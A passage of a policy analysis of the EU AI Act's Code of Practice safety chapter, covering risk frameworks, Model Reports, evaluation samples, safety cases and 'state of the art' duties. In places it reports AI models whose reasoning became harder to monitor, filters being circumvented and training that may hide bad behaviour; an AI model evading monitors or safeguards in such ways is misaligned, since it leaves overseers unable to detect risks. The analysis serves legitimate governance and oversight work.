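The estimates can be date ranges or probability distributions, and the company must state its assumptions and uncertainties. It may use forecasts made jointly with other providers. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, has since discussed joint forecasting. The estimates give the AI Office advance warning of more dangerous models. A year or two later, the Office can also compare them with what happened to see how well each company predicts its own progress.

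Each company sets its own level of acceptable risk and can update its Framework at any time, as long as the new version still meets the Chapter's standard. It could change a threshold shortly before a release, but it would have to give the reason in a changelog and send the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, was therefore only partly right to argue that fixing the criteria in advance at least keeps a company from loosening them when it wants to release a model.

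Commitment 8 divides internal responsibility for risk into four jobs: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. One sure way to meet this requirement includes giving the support and monitoring job to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. In October 2026, 15 months after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained how to interpret the commitment and provided a detailed checklist for dividing up the four jobs.

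Under Measure 1.2, the company must carry out the Framework. Before a release, it does a full assessment in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It does not have to repeat earlier work that is still valid.

The company must also review the Framework at least every 12 months, counting from the model's release. Under Measure 1.3, it checks whether its processes suit its models, now and over the coming year, and whether it has followed those processes. It records each departure and the reason for it. The company must do the review sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework no longer works, for instance after a near miss with its own model or a similar one from another company.

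These reviews would be useful to anyone revising the Code, because they record where a company's rules did not work in practice. But under Measure 1.4, companies have to send the AI Office only the Framework and its updates. The Office might never learn of a departure unless the company changed the Framework because of it or the Office asked for the company's records, as Measure 10.1 allows.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an example framework for an imaginary developer, which companies could use as a starting point. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Chapter, and also on California's frontier AI law and on elements common to developers' existing safety policies.

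### The model and its intended behaviour

Under Measure 7.1, the company begins its Model Report by describing the model's architecture, how it trained the model and on what data, what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and how it differs in these respects from the company's other models. The company also lists the versions it sells or uses and explains how their risks and safeguards differ. It must also describe how people use the model, including any use in building, supervising or testing other models, which bears on the risk of loss of control.

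The company must also provide a "model specification", which describes how the company intends the model to behave. This covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank different principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt, which is the text the model receives before a user's first message.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, showed in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) that these four items leave many questions open. For example, a principle against helping to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons does not settle whether the model may give general facts about them, which could help an attacker but also a student or a defender. The Chapter also refers to "the system prompt" as if there were only one, although xAI's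 Grok 4 had different prompts in its chat product and in its interface for software developers. OpenAI's specification has more than 30 principles, so hundreds of pairs could in theory conflict.

Chan bases his answer in each case on the purpose of the requirement, which he takes to be helping the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards suit the risks. On that reading, a company must include whatever could significantly affect systemic risk, explain how the model should handle conflicts that matter for that risk, and supply the prompts for all of its own products that use the model. He also suggests ways for the Office to spot omissions. For example, if a company advertises that its model can work alone for long periods, it presumably has intentions about the model's autonomy, and the specification should include them. An early version of the document Anthropic uses as its specification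 had no principles on autonomy.

This policy brief is not binding, but it shows how two companies could both meet the text of Measure 7.1 even if one wrote a single page and the other wrote a hundred.

### Evaluation results, samples and safeguards

The section under Measure 7.3 is the longest in the report and contains most of the evidence. In it, the company explains how it identified risks, how each risk could lead to harm, and how likely and how severe it expects the harm to be. It states its assumptions about how people will use the model. It also compares the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers have brought out its abilities as fully as they can. The third draft required this comparison only "as appropriate", but the final text requires it in every report.

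The company must then report all evaluation results that help in understanding the risks. For each evaluation, it describes the tasks, the scoring, the methods testers used to bring out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human scores, where a comparison exists. It also describes the testers' time, computing power and access, so that the AI Office can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or limited testing. The Chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

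For each relevant evaluation, the company gives the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection prevents the company from picking the ones that look best. The Office can use the samples to see what a test was like and whether an answer the company scored as harmless really was. Five samples give little information about how often something happens. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of its answers, the chance that at least one of five random samples shows it is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. That is about 67% for a behaviour that occurs in one answer out of five, and about 5% for one that occurs in one out of a hundred. For the rarer behaviour, the Office would need about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

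The Chapter requires the company to include any output, or record of the model's steps through a task, that materially affects the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can also request additional random samples, so the first five are most useful for deciding where to ask for more.

The company describes all its safeguards, why it considers them adequate, and what their limits are. The Chapter gives the example of training a model on instances of bad behaviour to stop that behaviour, which may make later instances harder to find. The company also names the attackers it wants its security to keep out and explains how its protections do so. If it has replaced one of the protections listed in the Chapter with another, it must show that the replacement achieves the same aim.

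### Outside evaluators, future plans and changes in the field

Under Measure 7.4, the company attaches any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements permit. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and attaching a report does not imply that the company endorses it. The company must also justify its choice of evaluator based on the evaluator's qualifications or, if it used no outside evaluator, show that one of the exemptions applied. The AI Office held a workshop on what evaluators' qualifications and independence should involve, and presented the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

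The company also describes in general terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, how later versions and more advanced models may differ in their abilities and behaviour, and what new safeguards it is planning. The AI Office has to treat these plans as subject to change. They give the Office a little of the information it would have received from the early report on each model, which the chairs dropped, but they are much less detailed and arrive only with the report on the previous model.

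Measure 7.5 concerns the whole field more than any one model. The company must tell the AI Office if its work on the model has revealed something that materially changes the risks that it and others need to manage. The measure's examples are a new way of making models more capable, an architecture that needs much less computing power, a training method that makes it easier to spread training across many sites, and written reasoning that humans can no longer follow well. A regulator could hardly discover most of these on its own. For example, if several companies reported that their models' reasoning was becoming harder to read, the Office would know that a safeguard many of them use was getting weaker, perhaps before any of them had published this.

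Smaller companies may give less detail throughout the Model Report, as far as their size and capacity make this necessary.

### The reasons for proceeding, and safety cases

Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, using the evidence in the other parts. The justification must include the safety margin, which is the allowance for error in case testers have missed some of the model's abilities or users find ways round the safeguards. The company must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

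A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its core is a justification that states the conditions under which it would no longer hold. British regulators formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and engineers now also use them for cars, hospitals and high-rise buildings.

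In a hypothetical example, a company argues that its new model does not materially raise the risk of a biological attack because novices with access to the model did little better at planning laboratory work than novices with a search engine, and because a filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests. The company also states that this argument would fail if someone found a reliable way past the filter, or if the company connected the model to software that runs laboratory equipment. If either happens, the company must update its Model Report.

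A full safety case would add, among other things, an explicit structure, in which the author breaks the main claim down into smaller claims and explains why the evidence supports each one. Engineers often draw this structure as a diagram. Feakins and colleagues criticised a published safety case for an AI system because it claimed that the system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cited evidence, but gave no argument linking the two. A Model Report could have the same gap, because its author has to give a detailed justification and all the relevant results but does not have to connect them item by item.

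A full safety case also includes an assessment of how much confidence the argument deserves. The Chapter's safety margin and statement of uncertainties cover part of this.

The larger difference is in timing. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues compared this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of many engineering decisions made during development, not because planes didn't crash in tests. They found that most work on safety cases for AI looks only at whether a finished model is safe to release. The Chapter goes further by requiring signatories to test their models during development and monitor them after release. But signatories have to complete the Model Report only around the time of release, and they don't have to argue in it that the way they built the model made it safer.

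A signatory could also treat the justification as a formality, writing a document that confirms a decision someone has already made. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected to safety cases for AI partly on these grounds. He argues that they distort how companies reason and that companies should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues replied that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence collected throughout development. The failure conditions in Measure 7.2 offer some protection, because a company must commit in advance to what would prove it wrong. They offer more protection when the company writes them precisely. For example, the AI Office could check for "a method that gets past the filter in more than one attempt in ten", but would have little use for a condition like "a significant change in the threat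 environment".

### A worked timeline

Suppose a company notifies the Commission that its new model meets the compute threshold, then puts the model on the market six weeks later, on Monday 1 March 2027. The company uses all the time the Chapter allows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 18 January 2027 | The company notifies the Commission |
| Monday 15 February | Last day to confirm the Framework, meaning that everyone who has to approve it within the company has done so |
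| Monday 22 February | Last day to give the AI Office the Framework, if the company confirmed it on 15 February |
| Monday 1 March | The model goes on the market. The company supplies an interim Model Report without delay |
| Monday 22 March | Last day for the full Model Report |
| Wednesday 1 September | Next periodic update of the Model Report |
| Wednesday 1 March 2028 | Last day for the yearly review of the Framework |

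In this example, the Framework's two deadlines, four weeks after the notification and two weeks before the release, both fall on 15 February. If the company had notified the Commission in November, it would have needed a confirmed Framework by December.

The full Model Report is normally due by the day of release. A company can take up to 15 business days longer, here until 22 March, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and any changes to the risk landscape (Measure 7.5). During the extension, the public can use the model while the Office has the company's reasons but may not have the evaluation results that support them.

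Measure 7.6 requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models, but does not fix when the six months begin. The update is due by 1 September if they run from the release, or 22 September if they run from the full report, so the earlier date is safer for the company. For each update, the company must redo the full risk assessment, except for the parts that still hold, and explain in a changelog what it changed and why.

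The company can skip the September update if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, or if the company is due to release a more capable model within a month, for example on 20 September. It can also skip the update if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an approved reference model for every risk the company has identified.

Other events force an earlier update. The general test is whether the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. Besides the failure conditions that the company itself listed, the Chapter's examples are:

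- a material change in the model, such as further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the company's evaluations were a poor guide, or much better methods of evaluation.

The deadline for an update depends on what prompted it. If the company wants to give its model a new tool, it must finish the assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. If outside researchers show that one of its tests badly underestimates what models can do, it must finish both within "a reasonable amount of time", which the Chapter does not define in days. In both cases, the company must send the AI Office the update within five business days of confirming it, unless it uses the 15-day extension.

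Some of these events happen outside the company. A developer can be obliged to reconsider its own model after a near miss at another developer, or after a university publishes a better test. Few other parts of the Chapter let one organisation's experience directly change what another has to do. This works only if developers hear about such events, but Model Reports are confidential.

### Who sees the reports

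Companies must give the AI Office the Framework without redactions, and may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it. On request, they must also supply more detailed records, such as descriptions of the model's architecture and their reasons for choosing one method over another. They must keep the main technical documentation for at least ten years after release. Article 78 of the Act requires the Office to protect confidential information it receives, such as trade secrets.

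Companies publish much less than they report to the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, a company publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It can remove whatever would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The company need not publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to an existing one. The Chapter does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company makes the initial decision. CSET criticised this limited disclosure for significantly reducing outside scrutiny of companies.

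OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such summary. It serves both as the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code and as the document that California's frontier AI law requires. When it released the text in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its separate Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that went beyond legal requirements. Readers can learn in general terms how OpenAI assesses the four specified risks, but they cannot compare the summary with the full version that the AI Office has.

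There are good reasons for confidentiality. Detailed results on biological weapons could help an attacker, and a company that expects its report to become public will probably write it more cautiously.

Other developers cannot learn from the reports directly. Only the AI Office has all of them, so any comparison has to come from there. Under the Chapter, a signatory drawing up its list of risks must take into account relevant information that the Office has sent it or published. The Office could, for instance, tell companies that three of their competitors had overlooked the same risk, without naming them, but it would have to be able to compare the reports first.

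### Whether the reports can be compared

In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The paper attributed this to the considerable discretion that current requirements give companies.

Suppose Company A reports that novices using its model completed 30% more steps of a laboratory task than novices using a search engine. Company B reports that its model answered 60% of an expert exam correctly, against 50% for human specialists. Both have reported results, scoring and a human baseline, as Measure 7.3 requires, but nobody could tell from these figures which model is more dangerous.

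GovAI also found gaps in what companies test. Most evaluations cover the ordinary public version of a model, with less attention to "trusted access" programmes, in which a company gives selected users different access. This can change the risk considerably, for example if a vetted laboratory gets a model with fewer restrictions. Little is also known about how companies follow up on worrying findings before and after release. A related GovAI report from June 2026, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare between models.

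The October report makes nine recommendations. Among the most important are that companies should report in a standard format how much a model helps someone with biological work, link each capability threshold to a specific response, and report how well their safeguards hold up against misuse. Companies could do much of this under the present Code, but according to GovAI some of the recommendations depend on guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. Companies' reports should allow people to find faults in what companies do under the Code and propose specific changes, as the October report does. But these recommendations came from a research organisation, and the AI Office has not yet changed the Code in response.

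A more basic criticism concerns what companies treat as worth reporting. In November 2026, Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argued that a model's safety depends on dozens of judgements that look technical but are really about values or business, and that companies still decide which of these to disclose. She gave three examples from public sources:

- When OpenAI tested what its model GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes. It assumed that a model which declined a dangerous task could have done it. This avoids underestimating the model at the cost of sometimes overestimating it.
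- OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard.
- Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later its chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it.

Martino Lena accepted that all of these decisions may be defensible. She objected that companies don't have to present them as decisions, so outsiders have nothing specific to challenge.

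The Chapter already covers more of this than she allowed. A company has to describe how it scored its evaluations, so the Model Report should include how it treated refusals. The company also has to justify accepting the risk, and the Chapter lists less readable reasoning as an example of a change it should report. Since the reports are confidential, the AI Office may also know more about all three cases than any outside critic. The UK institute example best supports her argument, because a company has to explain why it chose its evaluators but not why it excluded another. Even when the reports contain the information, its location and wording may differ from one report to the next.

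To address that problem, she proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life at which companies have to make value judgements. It could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. The next revision of the Code would require each company to locate its decisions in this taxonomy and give the principles behind them, but would not prescribe what to decide. The Office could then see which choices most companies share, and ask a company that regularly differs from the rest why it does. A first version of the taxonomy would not have to wait for the companies, because public documents already contain enough examples.

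### The case for leaving companies discretion

The strongest reason for the current approach is that nobody yet knows the best way to test these models. The recitals in the European Commission's text of the Chapter describe this as an evolving challenge. In them, signatories agree that a company that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently should be recognized for it, and that others might adopt its method. If the Code had prescribed one biological test in July 2025, companies might still be running it now, whether or not it was informative about current models. Using different methods also produces information that a single method would not, because when two tests of the same risk give conflicting results, at least one has a flaw that someone can look for.

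Safety engineers make a similar argument. Feakins and colleagues explain that safety cases belong to a style of regulation in which the authority sets a goal and the company shows how it has met it. They objected to a proposal to turn safety-case arguments for AI into fixed standards, because a safety case has to change with the system and its setting. Martino Lena also doubted that regulators could set fixed safety standards while the technology changes so quickly. The chairs' worry that companies would game the key performance indicators also supports this view.

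Under the recitals, the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, so a company with a modest model should not have to write as much as one whose model can find serious software vulnerabilities. A long standard form tends to work against this, because people fill in every box whatever the risk.

These are good arguments for letting companies choose their methods, but weaker ones for letting each company choose how it reports the results. A company could keep its own biological test and still state, in the same units as its competitors, how much better novices did with the model than without it. GovAI's standard format would allow roughly this, and Martino Lena's taxonomy would do the same for judgements that have no units. Neither would stop a company from inventing a better test. However, companies would prepare for whatever a common format measured, and a poor baseline in the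 first version would affect every report until someone changed it. The AI Office could limit these problems by starting with one area, such as biological risk, and by letting companies report further results in their own way.

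## Requirements that refer to the state of the art

The Chapter lets developers choose their own tests, but many of those tests must be "at least state-of-the-art". A method that met this standard in July 2025 may fall short two years later, so a developer's duties can become stricter without any change to the text. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, by the European think tank interface, describes the problem behind such wording, which is that specific rules for a fast-changing technology can be obsolete before they apply, while vague ones leave companies unsure what to do.

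### Three definitions

The glossary in the European Commission's text of the Chapter defines three terms:

- **Best practice** is what providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and reduce that risk.
- **State of the art** is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".
- **Appropriate** means "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. An appropriate measure can be a best practice, a state-of-the-art method, or something more innovative still.

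Best practice can be enough to satisfy "appropriate", which seems the easiest of these requirements to meet. However, signatories accept in Recital 1 that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a developer whose model fails simple biology questions probably doesn't need a long laboratory study to show that the model wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. The official PDF, copied in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), uses letters for the recitals, so Recital 1 is (a) there.

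The main measures divide as follows.

| Standard | Where the Chapter applies it |
|---|---|
| At least state of the art | The Framework (Measures 1.1 and 1.3); model evaluations (3.2); risk modelling (3.3); risk estimation (3.4); elicitation (Appendix 3.2); tests of whether safeguards work (Appendix 3.3) |
| Appropriate | Risk scenarios (2.2); monitoring after release (3.5); risk tiers and the safety margin (4.1); safety mitigations (5.1); security mitigations (6.2); resources for risk management (8.2) |
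| Fixed numbers | Five random samples from each relevant evaluation (7.3); deadlines for incident reports (9.3) |

Risk modelling means working out the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and risk estimation means judging how likely and how severe that harm is. Elicitation means bringing out a model's abilities as fully as possible, for instance by giving it better tools or more computing power.

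No measure requires best practice by name. The term matters because a best practice can count as appropriate.

Security mitigations must be appropriate, but Appendix 4 also lists specific ones that a developer must use or match, such as encryption with at least 256-bit security. The Chapter also sets a minimum for the attackers a developer must plan for, including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

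### How a requirement rises or stalls

Best practice depends on what providers accept, so it can stop improving or get worse if their standards do. Suppose developers commonly test biological risk by having novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help, and then most of them drop these studies because they are slow and expensive. If providers no longer accept the studies as the best method, the standard for best practice is lower, even though nobody has shown that the studies were uninformative.

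The definition doesn't specify how many providers have to agree. It also refers to all providers of models with systemic risk, so a company that refused to sign the Code could still influence what counts as best practice under it.

One company's judgement can become a reference point for others. In its example framework, METR bases a risk tier for chemical and biological weapons partly on the fact that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think treated those models as possibly reaching a similar threshold. A new model with similar scores on biological tests would be presumed to belong in the same tier. This is a sensible use of peers' experience, but any error in the original companies' judgement would carry over to the tier.

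The state of the art can rise without developers' agreement, because the definition ties it to research. If a university group published a better way to estimate the risk of a cyber-attack, developers would have to match it. Siméon Campos, founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, considered this one of the Code's largest effects. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, said that researchers previously had to persuade a company to adopt their work, which was very hard if it cost anything. He saw a substantial chance that the AI Office would ask for a good new method within 8 to 12 months, a forecast he made in the month the duties began to apply.

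If every provider adopts the best known method, that method becomes best practice, and under the definition the state of the art must go beyond it. A better method may not exist yet. In that case, the most reasonable reading is that the best existing method is enough.

Requirements for safeguards can also rise, though less directly. Safeguards only have to be appropriate, but developers must test them with state-of-the-art techniques, including attempts to get around them. Suppose a filter stops 99 of 100 attacks in last year's test but only 70 of 100 in a better one. The same filter may no longer count as "sufficiently robust", which Measure 5.1 requires.

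### An example with five developers

Suppose developers A to E each test their latest model, already on the market, on 100 hacking tasks, and every model completes 40. Each developer's Framework requires stronger safeguards at the next risk tier, which starts at 50%. Developer A then finds a new elicitation method, and its model completes 60 tasks with it. The model's abilities have not changed, so the earlier test underestimated them.

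If A publishes the method and others confirm that it works, the results might look like this.

| Developer | New score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Needs the next tier's safeguards |
| B | 60% | Needs the next tier's safeguards |
| C | 60% | Already has those safeguards |
| D | 47% | Stays in its tier, but 3 points below the threshold instead of 10 |
| E | 60%, with a cheaper method of its own | Needs the next tier's safeguards |

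B had accepted the risk because its model scored 40%, and it now has good reason to doubt that score. A much better evaluation method is also a ground for updating a Model Report, so B must repeat the full risk assessment, using elicitation at least as good as A's, and then add safeguards. B may have to restrict the model or take it off the market until the risk is acceptable again.

C can probably still justify its decision because it relied on safeguards rather than a low score. It may not have to act immediately, but if the model is one of its most capable, the next six-monthly update should use better elicitation.

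D's safety margin must allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, and for how accurate similar assessments have been. D has just learned that the usual test understated other models' abilities by 20 points, so it would struggle to defend a margin of 3.

The four have to do at least as well as A's technique, but they don't have to copy it, as E's result shows. The Chapter is less clear about when the duty begins. It doesn't specify how much confirmation is needed to establish a new state of the art, so B could argue that one published result is too little.

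Now suppose A describes the method only in its confidential Model Report. The AI Office learns of it because A must explain how it elicited the model, but the other four go on reporting 40%. Anyone who looked only at the scores would conclude that A had the most dangerous model, when A may just have tested more thoroughly.

It is unclear whether the four would then be in breach. The glossary doesn't limit the state of the art to published work, so on a literal reading they would fall short of a standard they could not have known about. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria that would avoid this result. A measure would count as state of the art only if it was technically feasible for providers to adopt (availability), its benefits justified its burden (proportionality), and it was open to independent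 scrutiny (verifiability). A secret method would fail at least the last test. According to The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026), partial disclosure may satisfy the availability criterion if full publication would raise security concerns.

Under these criteria, the four developers would comply with the Chapter and still underestimate their models' capabilities by up to 20 points. The Chapter's one partial safeguard against this is Appendix 3.2, which requires elicitation to at least match what relevant malicious users could achieve. If criminals worked out A's method for themselves, the other developers would have to match it even if A never published it.

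The AI Office could also ask the four how they elicited their models' capabilities, or encourage A to share its method. Recital 5 mentions the advantages of sharing evaluation methods but doesn't require it. A has a commercial reason to publish, since its competitors would then need the same costly safeguards. But a technique that elicits more capability from a model could be a valuable trade secret, and could help attackers.

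### Better methods, purpose and records

Recital 6 encourages innovations like E's more efficient method. Signatories agree there that such a method, if equally safe, advances the state of the art and merits "consideration for wider adoption". The recital also encourages precision, such as reducing biological risk without unduly limiting useful biomedical work, which takes more technical effort than blocking the whole subject. The state of the art can therefore come to require fewer resources or restrict users less, as well as become stricter.

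Recital 6 has limited force. It doesn't specify who judges whether E's method is as good as A's, and a developer can consider a method without adopting it. A developer that already meets the standard could ignore E's work without breaking any commitment.

Under Recital 9, signatories agree to interpret the whole Chapter in light of its objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, citing the rapid pace of AI development. A developer that keeps using a set of questions that all recent models answer perfectly has still run an evaluation, but the results no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Interpreted by its purpose, Measure 3.2 requires a harder test. A developer could use the same argument against a step that no longer provides any information about risk.

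Measure 10.1 makes these choices easier to examine later. A developer that relies on a best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer one to meet the Chapter must keep track of its reasons for doing so and give them to the AI Office on request. In the example, B would have to explain why it considered its old elicitation method good enough. The developer doesn't have to keep these reasons in one place until the Office asks, so they may be scattered across emails and meeting notes. If the Office asked all five companies, it could compare their reasons and see which companies had overlooked a better method.

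### Safe reference models

Appendix 2 lets a developer use an existing model as a benchmark and skip some duties for later models that are no riskier. The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on biological risk but not on cyber offence.

The existing model is a "safe reference model" if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the Chapter's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report to the AI Office.
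2. The developer knows enough about its architecture, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Chapter assumes this for a developer's own models. For a competitor's closed model, it would be difficult to show.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A new model is "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm, if it scores no higher on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks, and if no known difference between the models could materially increase the risk. The benchmarks can be quick to run, but they must cover both general abilities and those specific to the risk. The developer can disregard a minor increase in abilities that doesn't materially increase the risk. It must allow for uncertainty with a wide enough safety margin.

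If a model qualifies, its developer doesn't have to arrange external evaluation, publish a summary or give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer is also exempt from the six-monthly updates. The developer must still run its own evaluations and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison.

This rule is based on the proportionality principle in Recital 3, which also spares developers from repeating assessments that are still valid. Campos gave the example of a company that releases a large model and two smaller ones at once, like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that the large model is safe and gives the smaller ones similar safeguards, most of the work goes into the large one. Outside evaluators were scarce when the chairs wrote the Code, and fully testing a weaker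 model would have left them less time for a stronger one.

The exemption for models from before July 2025 is harder to defend on this ground, because there is no earlier assessment under the Chapter to repeat. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. All three could serve as reference models because of their release dates, whatever testing their developers had done. In effect, the Chapter treats the risk from models already on the market in July 2025 as acceptable unless there is reason to think otherwise. This helps developers of smaller models most, because a model that is clearly more capable than any from before that date can't qualify by comparison with those earlier models.

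Better testing can also end the exemption. Suppose an older model scored 40% on the hacking tasks and a newer one 39%. With A's elicitation method they score 60% and 59%. The newer model is still no riskier than the older one, but the older one has crossed the 50% threshold and may no longer count as safe. If it loses that status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

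Small increases might add up. If each new model scored two points more than the last and then became the reference for the next, five releases would take the score from 40% to 50%. It is unclear whether the Chapter allows this, because a reference model must have completed "the full systemic risk assessment", and the text does not specify whether a model that skipped external evaluation has done so.

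### Who decides what the phrase requires

Eder and colleagues pointed out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to settle competing claims about the state of the art. In practice, the developer decides first, when it chooses a method. The AI Office can disagree when it supervises the developer. If the dispute leads to a fine, the Court of Justice of the EU can review the decision to impose it.

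Other EU laws give a court little help in interpreting "state of the art". Kumari, Schiffner and Schmitz (2022), in *SMART*, found that EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity use the term without a binding definition, and that legal scholars call it an "undetermined legal concept". They turned to German law, where scholars place the state of the art between two other standards. The lower standard is the generally accepted rules of technology, which are proven in practice and accepted by most experts. The higher standard is the state of science and technology, which includes the latest scientific knowledge even if nobody can yet put it to use.

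The Chapter's terms don't fit this scale exactly. Best practice resembles the lowest German standard, but it depends on acceptance by providers rather than by experts. The Chapter's "state of the art" includes the forefront of research, so it is closer to the highest German standard than the German "state of the art" is. A developer could object to having to use a method that exists only in a laboratory. The availability criterion that Eder and colleagues proposed would meet this objection.

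Rules for machinery offer a more practical test. According to KAN (2021), a German body that works on workplace safety standards, manufacturers must adopt the most effective suitable solutions as soon as these become available at reasonable cost. KAN also noted that a technical standard's legal effect on third parties begins to change the day it is published, as technology advances. Kumari and colleagues described a similar problem in data protection, where a certificate may not prove compliance because its issuer doesn't constantly check whether the company has kept up. By the same reasoning, an elicitation method that the AI Office accepted in one Model Report might not be good enough for the next.

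Eder and colleagues argued that the wider community of experts should determine the state of the art, through peer review, independent reproduction of results and similar checks. They reasoned from the glossary that if the state of the art goes beyond what providers accept, providers' acceptance can't establish it. They proposed that anyone could submit a method to the AI Office. The Office would assess it, with help from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts where necessary, and announce any change. The Future Society, which co-wrote the memo, also recommended a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details.

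This is a good reading of the Chapter's wording, but it wouldn't remove providers' influence. Independent researchers often need access to a model to reproduce a result, and providers control access to the most advanced models. Peer review can also take longer than the time between two model releases.

Courts might also give "state of the art" a weaker meaning. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) called the phrase vague to the point of being circular, since it is unclear whether standards have to follow the state of the art or determine it. The article found that for medical devices the phrase seems closer to current good practice in industry. If a court applied that meaning to Article 55 of the Act, the state of the art would differ little from best practice, and providers would largely set their own standard again. The Chapter's definition is an argument against this reading,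 but it applies only to the Chapter, and the Act does not define the term.

The same article quoted the Commission's draft request for technical standards on AI, under which a method that was still experimental or technologically immature would not necessarily count as state of the art. If a harmonised standard for general-purpose models adopted that meaning, developers might be able to wait until a new test was well established before using it, whereas the Code can require them to use it earlier.

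## How the text of the Code can be revised or replaced

References to the state of the art can make the Chapter stricter without a change in its wording. But the list of four specified risks, the five random samples for each evaluation and the deadlines for incident reports will change only if the text is rewritten. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can have the Code revised. A harmonised standard or common rules adopted by the Commission could also replace it.

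| Route | Legal basis | Who starts it | Who decides | What signatories must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | Article 56(8) | The AI Office | The Commission assesses the new text, and each provider decides whether to sign it | Nothing, unless they sign |
| Harmonised standard | Articles 40 and 55(2) | The Commission, by a request to the European standards bodies | The standards bodies adopt the standard, and the Commission publishes a reference to it | Follow the standard if they want a presumption of conformity |
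| Common rules | Article 56(9) | The Commission | The Commission, after a vote by a committee of member states | Follow the rules, like every other provider |

### Revision under Article 56(8)

Under paragraph 8 of *Article 56*, the AI Office "shall, as appropriate, also encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation" of codes, "in particular in light of emerging standards". "Shall" makes this a duty, but "as appropriate" lets the Office judge when a revision is needed. The paragraph does not set a deadline or specify who writes the new text.

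Article 56(1) uses the same words, "encourage and facilitate", for drawing up a code. In 2024 the AI Office did this by appointing independent chairs, who wrote the text. It could do so again for a revision, or choose a shorter process with fewer participants. The recital on codes of practice (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 116*) recommends working with national authorities and suggests consulting civil society and the Scientific Panel. However, it covers drawing up codes and does not mention revising them, and recitals only guide interpretation. A quick revision discussed mainly with providers might therefore be lawful, though it would revive the complaints about privileged access from the first drafting.

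Other bodies can ask for a revision but cannot start one. Under Article 66 of the Act, the AI Board may issue recommendations on codes of practice on its own initiative, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the 2026 changes marked. Signatories and civil society groups have no comparable formal right.

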